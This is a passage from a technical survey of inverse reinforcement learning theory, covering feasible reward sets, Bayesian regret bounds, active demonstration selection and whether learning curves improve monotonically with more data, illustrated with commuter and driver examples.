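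The counterexample needs only one feature and one decision. A driver chooses the left or right lane at one of a million junctions, each equally likely. The left lane is worth θ at every junction, with θ between −1 and 1, and the right lane is worth 0. If she always keeps left, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible, but if she keeps right at one junction and left at the rest, only θ = 0 is feasible, because both lanes must be equally good. The two feasible sets are 1 apart, and a learner can't tell which is correct without checking all million junctions.

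The result depends heavily on the strict definition, under which one exception in a million rules out every reward but zero. Lazzati and colleagues extend the theorem to drivers who may lose up to some known amount compared with the best policy. But if that amount is 0.1, the feasible values of θ run from −0.1 to 1 for the driver without an exception and from −0.1000001 to 1 for the driver with one. The theorem still holds, but the difference matters only to a learner that needs precision to seven decimal places.

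### Degrees of fit

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a score, the amount that the demonstrator would be losing if r were her reward:

C(r) = max_π J_r(π) − J_r(π_E)

The feasible set contains exactly the rewards with a score of 0. In one example, a person eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has a score of 0.01. If the muffin's reward is 0 instead, the score is 1. The feasible set excludes both rewards, although the first describes the person much better. For the driver with one exception, θ = 1 has a score of one in a million.

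Their algorithm takes a candidate reward and reports whether its score is below a chosen threshold. It estimates J_r(π_E) by averaging the candidate's total reward over the demonstrations, and it estimates the best achievable value by exploring the environment. If the estimated score is accurate to within ε, only candidates whose true score is within ε of the threshold can end up on the wrong side. For K candidates with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of demonstrations needed is

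2H²/ε² · log(4K/δ)

With H = 12, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.6, which is 5% of the largest possible total, this gives about 3,500 demonstrations for one candidate and 9,000 for a thousand. These counts don't depend on the number of states. The amount of exploration needed generally does, but with d linear features it is of order H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε², regardless of the number of states.

As with plain reward distance, any reward gets a good score if its numbers are small enough, even one that reverses the demonstrator's preference. Rescaling the candidates before comparing them, as STARC metrics do, would remove this weakness.

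The score also doesn't remove the problem of missing data. In the café example, the rewards (0.5, 0.25, 1) have a score of 0 if the café is never open and 0.75 if it is always open. When the recordings are fixed, Lazzati and colleagues compute the best and worst scores that the data allow.

### Imperfect demonstrators

According to Lazzati and colleagues, Poiani and colleagues in 2024 studied demonstrators who are not optimal but whose loss stays below a known limit. Observing them can shrink the feasible set. In the commuter example, the advantage of the direct road is g = x − y − qz, and the optimal commuter's choices show only that g ≥ 0. If a neighbour always takes the detour and we know he loses at most 0.2 by doing so, then g ≤ 0.2. We can also learn q from his trips, which we could not do from any number of the commuter's.

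If we also know that he loses at least 0.1, then g lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and a reward of zero is no longer feasible. This knowledge has to come from outside the demonstrations, and a mistake in it can rule out the true reward. For example, if he actually loses 0.5 by taking the detour, a limit of 0.2 excludes the true reward, and more data would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong set.

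A suboptimal demonstrator can also narrow down the reward if we know a limit on her average loss. Suppose the only driver takes the direct road on 90% of days and loses at most 0.05 a day on average. If the direct road is better by g, she loses 0.1g a day on average, so g is at most 0.5. If the detour is better, she loses 0.9 times its advantage, so that advantage is at most 0.056. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a one-sided error measure, the largest regret of the truly best policy under any remaining reward. If the direct road is truly better, this error is 0.056. Recording her for longer won't reduce it, but a tighter limit on her loss would.

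Learning from an imperfect demonstrator need not take more data than learning from an optimal one. The 2025 algorithm has the same sample-size bounds for both, provided the imperfect demonstrator's loss is known to lie within a given range. It uses the same two estimates in both cases, but for an imperfect demonstrator it compares their difference with that range instead of with zero.

### Learning from frequencies

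For soft-optimal demonstrators, the frequency of each action is informative, so more demonstrations keep improving the estimate. Given β and the transition probabilities, the learner can put the observed frequencies into Cao and colleagues' formula, but it still needs a rule for choosing the arbitrary state values v. One natural rule is least squares, which picks the reward function whose squared entries have the smallest sum. For the original commuter, with β = 1 and a preference of 1 for route A, this rule gives rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. If the record shows route A on 69 days out of 100, it gives 0.40 and −0.40.

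The error falls as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, and is larger for rare actions. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability p, then after n visits to the state the standard error of log π is about √((1 − p)/(np)). With 10,000 visits, that is 0.017 for an action she takes 25% of the time and 0.1 for one she takes 1% of the time. Dividing by β gives the error in the reward, apart from the effect of v. When the reward depends on only a few features, the learner can pool evidence across states, and the fast rates in the last section rely on this.

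Least squares gives a unique answer, but not necessarily the true one. Suppose the café is always open, and the commuter's rewards are 0.5 for the direct road, −0.9 for the road to the café and 0.8 for the stop. Her choices reveal only that g = 0.6. The least-squares solution among all rewards with that value is (0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The estimate converges to these numbers at the usual rate, wrongly implying that she dislikes the café.

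## Bounds the learner can compute from its own data

The sample sizes so far are chosen before the learner sees any data, so they have to cover the demonstrator who is hardest to learn from. Suppose the learner watches the commuter and then always takes the route she took more often, and its loss must be at most 0.2 a day with probability at least 95%. The hardest case is a commuter whose preference for the better route is just above 0.2, because she takes that route on only 55% of days. Hoeffding's inequality needs 604 days of observations to guarantee the required loss in this case.

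A learner that has already watched her can compute a bound from the record itself. Suppose she took route A on four days out of five. If every θ between −3 and 3 was equally plausible beforehand, this record implies with 95% probability that always taking A loses at most 0.2 a day. That probability is a degree of belief about her preference, given this one record. The 604-day guarantee uses the same numbers, but it limits how often the learner goes wrong over all the records she might produce, for any fixed preference.

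### A posterior over rewards

The second kind of statement comes from Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2007. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The product runs over the observed states and actions in D, and Q is the optimal action value under R. The result is the posterior, which for the commuter's five days is proportional to p⁴(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) is her chance of taking A. This posterior gives a 7.6% chance that B is the better route and a 5% chance that θ is below −0.2.

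The prior can encode knowledge about the task. When most states probably have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero. With this prior, if the demonstrator is optimal and its policy is fully known, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm selects. They also prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. More data can't raise this minimum expected loss on average over the prior, as the next section explains.

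In larger problems nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so learners usually approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible rewards that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with N states and a uniform prior, their walk gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows only as N². The theorem requires the largest reward to shrink as 1/N. They consider this harmless because the learner can rescale the rewards afterwards, but I don't think it is. With 100 states, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and no reward above 0.01, no action is more than 1.22 times as likely as another, so the theorem covers demonstrators who act almost at random.

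Each step of the walk also requires some planning to find Q. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this planning by sampling values of Q and computing the rewards from them. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replace sampling with a fitted Gaussian approximation, which allows learning from the raw pixels of two Atari games. They point out that an earlier fast method greatly understated the uncertainty because it kept only a single estimate of Q. Any bound computed from such a posterior would be too low.

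### From posterior to bound

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the posterior into an upper bound on the regret of any policy:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the policy's regret, as if that reward were the true one.
3. Sort the N regrets and find the α-quantile, such as the value that 95% of them don't exceed. Finance calls this the value at risk.
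4. Move a little further up the list, because N samples locate the quantile only roughly.

For 95% confidence in the last step, the N sampled regrets are sorted from smallest to largest, and the bound is the one at position Nα + 1.645√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up. The paper's settings give about 495 samples, so with α = 0.95 the bound is the 478th smallest regret instead of the 471st. This correction covers only the error from simulating the posterior, not errors from a wrong prior or behavioural model.

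They tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain, γ = 0.9 and weights whose absolute values add up to 1. Optimal demonstrators supplied trajectories of 100 steps. The policy under test came from Abbeel and Ng's method, so Syed and Schapire's worst-case theorem also applies to it. The table gives the average upper bound on its regret.

| Demonstrations | Posterior bound (α = 0.95) | Worst-case bound |
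|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The posterior bound was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of trials. Brown and Niekum calculate that the worst-case bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. I get about half that number from the formula in their appendix, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. Because each cell has one type of terrain, no policy on these grids can lose more than 10, so a bound of 47 or 142 doesn't rule out any possible loss.

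The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When the prior and the behavioural model are both right, Bayes' rule already implies that a 95% bound holds at least 95% of the time on average, so the test mostly checks the computation. They also removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations because these could distort the likelihood. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, this discards the frequencies that show how strong a preference is. For example, a hundred days of commuting would be reduced to one day on each route, with no record of how often the commuter chose each one.

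Another experiment tested the bounds when the behavioural model was wrong. The demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. The bounds were accurate when the learner assumed a β between 1 and 10, but with β = 50 they were often below the true regret because the learner treated the random moves as deliberate.

The method also compares policies well. Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving in a simulator to bound the regret of a safe driver who kept to the right lane, a driver who ignored other cars, and a driver who tried to hit them. The posterior bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranked the three correctly. A worst-case bound based on feature averages gave 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11, ranking the safe driver last. The worst-case bound has to cover the possibility that the demonstrator cares only about lanes, and the safe driver's choice of lanes differed most from the demonstration.

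### When to stop asking

If the bound is too high, the learner can ask for another demonstration. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) have the learner stop asking once its 95% bound on regret falls below a threshold. They divide regret by the gap in return between the best policy and a random one, so a threshold of 0.1 means losing at most a tenth of that gap.

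In simulated grid and driving tasks, the rule almost always stopped when the true regret was below the threshold. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that stops when the learned policy matches held-out demonstrations. A third rule, which stops when the learned policy no longer changes, used slightly fewer demonstrations but made many more mistakes. For a threshold of 0.1 in the grid task, Trinh and colleagues calculate that Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires 1.6 million demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's requires 3.7 million.

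The rule was also tested with 11 people, whose demonstrations were suboptimal 14% of the time in the grid and 8% in the driving task. With a threshold of 0.3, it stopped after they had demonstrated about a quarter of the states, compared with 60% or more for the rule that holds demonstrations back. The participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations, the robot wrongly signaled that it was ready less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

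### Choosing the next demonstration

The learner can also use a bound to choose where to watch the demonstrator next. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes Brown and Niekum's bound for each starting state and asks the demonstrator about the state with the highest bound. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, choosing states this way reduced the number of demonstrations needed by 13%. The method has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it will need.

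Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a guarantee for the PAC-EIG method (EIG is expected information gain). In each state, the learner plans to take the action most likely to be optimal. It then sorts every other action into one of three classes: no better than the planned action, better by less than (1 − γ)ε, or better by at least that much. If no action in any state falls into the last class, the policy's total regret is below ε.

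The learner doesn't know the classes, but the posterior gives their probabilities. It asks for a demonstration from the state where it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about them the most. The theorem bounds the expected number of single-action demonstrations until some policy has regret below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to one half:

4 log(3) · |S|²|A|³(|A| − 1)⁴ / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

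In the proof, as long as no policy meets the condition, there is a state where the planned action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being worse than the optimal action by at least (1 − γ)ε, and a probability of at least 1/|A| of being optimal. A soft-optimal demonstrator would behave differently in the two cases, so watching her in that state yields at least a fixed minimum of information. The learner's initial uncertainty about the classes is finite, so it can gain that much only a finite number of times before some policy meets the condition.

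The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities, a known β and a posterior computed exactly. Bajgar and colleagues describe it as the first guarantee of this kind for active IRL with noisy demonstrators. Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proved a sample-complexity bound for a different active method.

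The bound is too large to be useful as a sample size. For the commuter with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, it gives 21,400 days, compared with Hoeffding's 604. For a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it gives about nine trillion demonstrations. In experiments on such grids, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition within 50 demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. It is mainly useful for showing that the method can't get stuck, as some earlier heuristics can.

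With one of these heuristics, by Kweon and colleagues, the learner asks about the states where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a jail cell that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the demonstrator picks one at random and stays unpredictable however often the learner watches. The learner using this heuristic asked about the jail cell every time and learned nothing, while the learner using PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials.

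A heuristic by Lopes and colleagues ranks states by how uncertain the learner is about the demonstrator's action probabilities. Suppose the learner knows that one action in a state is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. The first action is clearly better, but the learner is still unsure how likely the demonstrator is to choose it, so the heuristic can rank this state above one where the best action is unknown.

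Choosing the state with the highest bound on regret can also waste a question. Suppose the first junction on a trip has roads worth 2 and −2, the second has roads worth 10 and −10, and the learner doesn't know which road is better at either junction. The bound is higher at the first junction because trips from there continue to the second, so the learner asks about the first. With γ = 0.9 and trips equally likely to start at either junction, the expected regret is 10.5. Learning which road is better at the first junction reduces it only to 9.5, while learning this at the second reduces it to 1. In practice, this heuristic performed about as well as PAC-EIG on grids where every state was an equally likely start.

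### If the prior or the behavioural model is wrong

PAC-EIG's 1 − δ is a probability under the learner's own posterior. The PAC guarantees in earlier sections hold for each possible reward function separately, while a Bayesian guarantee holds on average over rewards drawn from the prior. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

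Suppose the learner chooses the more frequent route in a five-day record and computes its 95% bound under a uniform prior on θ from −3 to 3. The bound is too low in 2% of five-day records for a commuter who prefers one route by 1, and in 11% for one who prefers it by only 0.3. If the learner instead checks the bound every evening and stops once it is 0.2 or less, it stops on the wrong route at least 13% of the time for the second commuter. Averaged over the prior, the error rate is still at most 5%, but it can be higher for a commuter with a weak preference.

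Someone with a different prior should also draw a different conclusion from the same record. If she had initially thought route B was nine times as likely as A to be the better one, she would still give B a 42% chance of being better after seeing A chosen on four days out of five. With enough data, the two would agree about θ, as long as neither had ruled out the true value.

They can disagree about anything that behaviour doesn't determine, such as how the value of the café detour is split between its two roads. Beliefs about such things come from the prior, no matter how many trips the learner records, and a confident but mistaken prior causes harm when the roads change. A 95% bound is therefore much more reliable for the environment where the learner collected its data than for a new one.

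The behavioural model matters at least as much. If the learner sees route A taken on four days out of five, the 95% bound on regret is 0.06 assuming β = 2, 0.20 assuming β = 1 and 0.89 assuming β = 0.5. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) notes that a 95% credible interval need not cover the truth 95% of the time when the model of the data is wrong. Someone who doubts the assumptions therefore learns from the bound only what a person who accepted both the prior and the model should believe. A sceptic can recompute the bound under several priors and values of β and use the highest result, but this protects her only if one of the combinations is about right.

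Some methods do not need a prior. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) derives confidence intervals for policy values and other quantities that depend on the reward, but their coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples. Villin and colleagues prove that, after enough demonstrations, the true weights lie within a certain region around the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever those weights are. The region's size and shape depend on the true weights, so the learner can only approximate it. Both of these methods assume a soft-optimal demonstrator. If she isn't one, or if the assumed β is wrong, Villin and colleagues' regret bounds gain an error term proportional to how far she falls short of the assumed behaviour.

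## Whether more data always helps

Nearly every bound so far shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, so it is tempting to conclude that the learner keeps getting better. Whether it does depends on what "better" means. There are at least five possibilities:

1. Improvement at every step: no new observation ever increases the error.
2. Improvement for every truth: whatever the true reward is, the expected error over random records never rises with the number of observations.
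3. Improvement on average: the expected error never rises once it is also averaged over a prior on the true reward.
4. A falling bound: the proven upper limit on the error never rises.
5. A rising fit: each new estimate fits the data collected so far at least as well as the previous estimate does.

Improvement at every step implies improvement whatever the truth is, which in turn implies improvement on average. Neither converse holds, and a falling error bound or an improving fit implies none of the three. A learning curve plots error against the amount of data. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) distinguishes the curve for a single record, the expected curve for one problem, and the curve averaged over many problems.

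A rising fit is the easiest to get, because any learner that maximises the likelihood has it by definition. If the commuter takes route A on 73 of the first 100 days and route B on day 101, the estimate of θ moves away from the true value, as in the first section, but the log-likelihood of the 101 days rises from −59.64 under the old estimate to −59.62 under the new one. The monotonicity lemma of Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, which the next section examines, also concerns the likelihood of the demonstrations.

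With noisy observations, a learner can guarantee that its error never grows only if it never changes its estimate. Suppose θ is either 1 or −1, and the current estimate lies between them. A soft-optimal commuter can produce any record under either value, so neither value can be ruled out. Moving the estimate up increases the error if θ is −1, and moving it down increases the error if θ is 1.

### A second day that does harm

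It is more reasonable to require that a learner improve with more data whatever the true reward is, but a sensible learner can fail this requirement too. Suppose the learner watches the commuter for n days and then always takes the route she took more often, choosing B in a tie. She takes A with probability 0.731. The table gives the probability that the learner chooses the wrong route, for her and for a second commuter who prefers B by the same amount.

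| Days observed | Commuter prefers A | Commuter prefers B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.072 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.294 | 0.062 | 0.178 |

After two days, the learner is right about the first commuter only if she took A both times, which has a probability of 0.731² = 0.534. A wrong choice leaves her worse off by 1 a day, so the first column of probabilities is also the expected regret. The learner is consistent (its error goes to zero with unlimited data), but its expected regret rises on every even-numbered day.

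Meanwhile, the bound falls every day. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of choosing the wrong route for either commuter after n days is at most exp(−2n(0.731 − 0.5)²), which is 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 for the first three days. A falling bound therefore doesn't guarantee that each extra day of data reduces the error for both commuters, or even the average error. If nine commuters in ten prefer A, the average error rises from 0.269 after one day to 0.426 after two.

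An extra day of data can also raise the probability of error when there are no ties. Suppose route A has a toll of 0.5, which still leaves it better by 0.5, and the learner takes A only if its maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is above 0.5. One day on each route gives an estimate of 0, so the learner chooses B. Two days on A and one on B give log 2, or about 0.69, so it chooses A. The probabilities of error after one, two and three days are again 0.269, 0.466 and 0.178.

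Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) explain in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* that PAC guarantees have the same limitation. A PAC theorem gives an upper bound on the error that falls as data increases, but the error itself can rise and fall below that bound. They also describe a learner that memorises its data, returning the majority label among identical earlier inputs and a default label for any new input. Its expected error never rises, but it has no PAC guarantee when the set of inputs is infinite.

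### Candidate sets that only shrink

A stronger result holds when observations contain no errors. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and the learner keeps every reward that fits all the observations so far. A new observation can remove candidates but never add any, and it never removes the true reward. For any fixed policy, the largest regret over the remaining candidates, called the worst-case regret, therefore can't rise. If the learner always picks the policy that minimizes worst-case regret, the worst-case regret of its chosen policy can't rise either.

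Classification theory uses the same idea. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) defines a "consistent monotone rule" as one that outputs a set containing none of the observed points and never growing as more points arrive. The set might be all the junctions where the remaining candidates disagree about the best turn. Each observation then lowers the probability of meeting such a junction or leaves it unchanged.

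The regret under the true reward can still rise. Suppose an optimal commuter prefers route A to route B by θ = 0.1, but the learner knows only that θ lies between −3 and 3. The learner must choose a route for a day when A has a toll of 1, and it picks the one with the smaller worst-case regret. Taking A could lose as much as 4 and taking B at most 2, so it chooses B, which is the better route that day. Now suppose it first sees her take A on a day without tolls. This shows that θ is at least 0, so taking A on the toll day could lose at most 1, while taking B could still lose 2. The learner switches to A and loses 0.9. The observation was accurate and reduced the learner's worst-case regret from 2 to 1, but it raised the actual regret from 0 to 0.9.

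If the commuter is soft-optimal, a single day on route B would wrongly remove every positive θ. The learner can instead compute a confidence set after each observation and keep only the rewards that belong to all the sets so far. The intersection of these sets never grows, and it contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ if the sets' failure probabilities sum to at most δ. But if the true reward is ever excluded, no later observation can bring it back.

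### A Bayesian with the right prior

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower the expected utility of an agent who updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best option. For IRL, the options are policies and the unknown state of the world is the reward function. With D standing for the record that the learner is about to see,

max_π Σ P(R) J_R(π) ≤ Σ P(D) max_π Σ P(R | D) J_R(π)

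where the sums run over possible rewards R and possible records D. The left side is the expected value of the best policy chosen now, and the right side is the expected value of waiting and choosing afterwards. To prove the inequality, write P(R) as the average of P(R | D) over the possible records. The left side then becomes the maximum of an average, which can never exceed the average of the maxima. The expected value of the truly best policy, averaged over the prior, doesn't depend on the data, so expected regret can't rise.

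The last column of the table illustrates the theorem. If both commuters are equally likely, taking the more frequent route is the best choice under Bayes' rule, and either route is equally good after a tie. The average error never rises, but it doesn't fall on the second day either, because nothing the learner could see that day would make switching routes strictly better. The two sides of the inequality are equal whenever one policy remains best after every possible record.

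More data can reduce the average error while increasing the error for a particular person. Suppose the learner correctly believes that 90% of commuters prefer A by 1 and the rest prefer B by 1. It starts by choosing A, with an error of 10%. Seeing a commuter take B for one or two days doesn't change its choice, but seeing her take B three days in a row does. After three days the average error is 7.8%, but the error for a commuter who prefers A has risen from zero to 1.9%, the chance that she takes B on all three days.

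The prior has to be right. The learner that breaks ties in favour of B behaves like a Bayesian who thinks B is very slightly more likely to be the better route. If nine commuters in ten prefer A, the learner's average error rises on the second day, as calculated above.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions. The prior must be a proper probability distribution, the agent must follow through on its plans for using the evidence, and its choice must not affect the probabilities of the states. The last condition fails in many games because one player's choice changes what the other is likely to do. Extra information can then lower expected utility. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion false.

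A learner that is unsure of its prior might use a set of priors and judge each policy by its lowest expected value over the set. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can't reduce this guaranteed value if the learner can ignore it. If the learner has to act on the information, the value can fall.

### Learning curves that rise

Loog and colleagues proved that several standard methods can fail to improve with more data, even when their error is measured by the same quantity they minimise in training. One of their examples can be recast as a passenger rating taxi trips. The learner predicts each rating as a weight times the trip's length. Almost all trips have length 0.1, one in 100,000 has length 1, and the passenger rates every trip 1. Predicting that rating correctly takes a weight of 10 for short trips and 1 for long ones.

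After a single trip, which is almost certainly short, the learner has a weight of 10 and an expected squared error of 0.00082. More data makes it more likely that the record includes a long trip. One long trip among 100 lowers the weight to about 5.5 and worsens the prediction for all the short ones. At 100 trips, the expected squared error is 0.00101, about 24% higher than after one trip. The error falls again only when the record has enough short trips to outweigh a single long one.

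The general theorem covers linear models without an intercept that minimise squared error, absolute error or the hinge loss (a common training loss for classifiers). If the inputs can take any value near zero, then for every sample size, however large, there is some distribution of data for which an extra example raises the expected loss. In experiments by Loog and colleagues, adding an intercept didn't remove the problem, and regularisation, which penalises large weights, turned a falling loss curve into one that rises in places.

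These examples all involve a model that can't fit the data exactly. Loog and Viering describe two other patterns, peaking and dipping. In peaking, the error rises to a maximum when the number of examples is close to the number of input features, then falls again. This can happen even with a correct model, because at that point the fitted weights are extremely sensitive to noise. In dipping, the error starts to rise at some sample size and never returns to its earlier low. It requires both a wrong model and a training objective that differs from the measure of error.

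An IRL learner that maximises likelihood but is judged by regret can meet both conditions for dipping. Suppose route A is better for the commuter by 1 on four days out of five, but the fifth day is icy and B is better by 10. The learner has no data on ice and looks for one route to take every day. Always taking A loses 2 a day on average, while always taking B loses 0.8. But the commuter takes A on 58% of days. A learner that picks the route it has seen the commuter take most often has an expected loss of 1.50 after one day of observation, 1.55 after three and 1.95 after 101, and the loss approaches 2 as the data accumulate. Choosing a route by coin flip has a lower expected loss of 1.4.

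### Learners built to improve

An obvious remedy is to replace a model only when a new one tests better. In *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) compare each new classifier with the current one on fresh data and switch only if a statistical test finds the new one better at significance level α. The error then never rises over n rounds, each using a new batch of data, with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.05, this guarantee is only about 60% for ten rounds, and a 95% guarantee for a hundred rounds requires an α of about 0.0005. Such a strict test needs a lot of fresh data to detect a real improvement. When Viering and colleagues used small batches and a small α, the learner sometimes kept an old model permanently.

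In 1996, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no classifier could be consistent for every distribution and also have an expected error that never rises with more data, whatever the distribution. The question stayed open until Pestov (2021), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, constructed such a classifier for problems with two labels.

A consistent learner must eventually draw finer distinctions, and each new distinction can raise the error. Suppose half of a driver's trips are to work and half to the gym. She takes route B on 10% of the trips to work and route A on all other trips. A learner that ignores the destination and follows the majority of three random trips mispredicts 5.65% of her trips. A learner that treats the destinations separately, with three trips to each, mispredicts 6.12%, although it has twice as much data. Distinguishing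 the destinations has no benefit here, since A is the best prediction for both, and it makes the learner more likely to be misled by an unlucky sample of trips to work.

Pestov's learner splits a category only when fresh data show that both labels are reasonably common in it. Splitting is dangerous when nearly all of a category has the same label, but a large enough sample makes it safe when the labels are more mixed. The learner updates less and less often, and it repeats its old predictions between updates.

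*Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to turn any classification method into one whose expected error never rises with more data. The resulting learner switches to a newer model if it looks better on test data, but it also adds random noise to its predictions and reduces that noise as data accumulate. The noise is needed because, when the newer model is actually worse, any chance of choosing it by mistake raises the expected error above that of the older one. Reducing the noise lowers the error by enough to offset the occasional wrong switch. Noise only raises the error if the model is better than guessing, so with two labels the learner first checks whether reversing all the predictions would improve them.

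The loss in accuracy is moderate. With m examples, the new learner's expected error is at most the original learner's error at some sample size between about m/30 and m, plus a term of order √(log m/m). But the method achieves monotonicity partly by making the learner worse than necessary when data are scarce. It also controls the share of wrong predictions, which counts all mistakes equally. An IRL learner could predict more of the demonstrator's actions correctly and still lose more reward if its remaining mistakes occur where errors reduce reward more.

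### Maximum likelihood and the reverse KL divergence

Loog and his co-authors also asked whether maximum likelihood always improves with more data when the model is correct, whatever the true distribution. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that it does in several important cases. Variants of the AI model GPT-5.2 Pro produced all the proofs. Sellke and Yin prompted the models to generalise the results, checked the arguments and edited the text.

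One case is a normal distribution with known mean and unknown variance. Loog and colleagues had shown that its expected log-loss can rise with more data when the data come from some other distribution. Sellke and Yin show that if the data are normal, the loss falls with every observation from the third onwards, and that each observation reduces it by less than the one before.

Their most general result concerns the reverse KL divergence, KL(P̂‖P), where P̂ is the fitted model and P the true one. It covers exponential families, which are models of the form

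P(x) ∝ exp(w·T(x))

where T(x) is a list of features of the observation x. Maximum likelihood again matches the observed feature averages. The proof has three steps:

1. The average of n + 1 observations equals the average of n + 1 smaller averages, each of which leaves out one observation.
2. The reverse KL divergence is a convex function of the observed averages. Its value at the overall average is therefore at most the mean of its values at the smaller averages.
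3. Each smaller average has the same distribution as an average of n observations. Taking expectations shows that the expected divergence with n + 1 observations is at most the expected divergence with n.

Sellke and Yin don't discuss IRL, but their result appears to apply to the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. Suppose that transitions are deterministic, rewards are linear in known features, and all trajectories have the same starting state and number of steps. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the trajectories form an exponential family with their feature totals as sufficient statistics. If the model is correct and the trajectories are independent, the expected reverse KL divergence of the fitted model should never rise with more trajectories. This inference doesn't cover random transitions.

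The theorem also requires the estimate to exist, but a record of any length can consist entirely of days on A, which makes the estimate of θ infinite. In general, no finite weights fit when the observed feature averages lie on the edge of what mixtures of trajectories can produce. Including limiting models such as "always A" in the family fixes this. The reverse KL divergence stays finite for them because the true model gives every trajectory some probability, and it remains convex, so the three steps still work.

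For the commuter, the expected reverse KL divergence is 0.58 after one day, 0.31 after two and 0.21 after three. The expected forward divergence, KL(P‖P̂), is infinite at every sample size, because there is always some chance that the fitted model gives zero probability to a route she sometimes takes.

Regret can still rise because it isn't a convex function of the observed averages. A small change in the estimated reward can change which policy looks best, and regret then jumps. Suppose the two-day record is one day on A and one on B. Leaving out one day at a time gives the estimates "always A" and "always B", whose reverse KL divergences are 0.31 and 1.31, with a mean of 0.81. The combined estimate of 50% has a divergence of only 0.12. The one-day estimates have regrets of 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, but the combined estimate has a regret of 1 if ties go to B. The second day therefore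 roughly halves the expected divergence but raises the expected regret from 0.269 to 0.466.

### A limit on total mistakes

A weaker guarantee, which is easier to achieve, limits only the total number of mistakes or the total loss, so the learner may still get worse from time to time.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Her reward in each task is a fixed part, which the learner doesn't know, plus a known part specific to the task. For a driver, the fixed part might be courtesy to pedestrians and the task might be parallel parking. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's loss is more than ε, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the best policy.

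The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate weights and acts as if the weights at its centre, c, were the true ones. Let g be the feature expectations of the person's policy minus those of the learner's, and r the known part of the reward. After a mistake, (w + r)·g > ε for the true weights w, because her policy is better by more than ε. But (c + r)·g ≤ 0, because the learner's policy was the best one for c. Subtracting gives

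(w − c)·g > ε

so the true weights lie on a known side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

With d weights, each such cut reduces the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))). No cut removes any weights that are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume can't shrink forever. Amin and colleagues conclude that the total number of mistakes is at most

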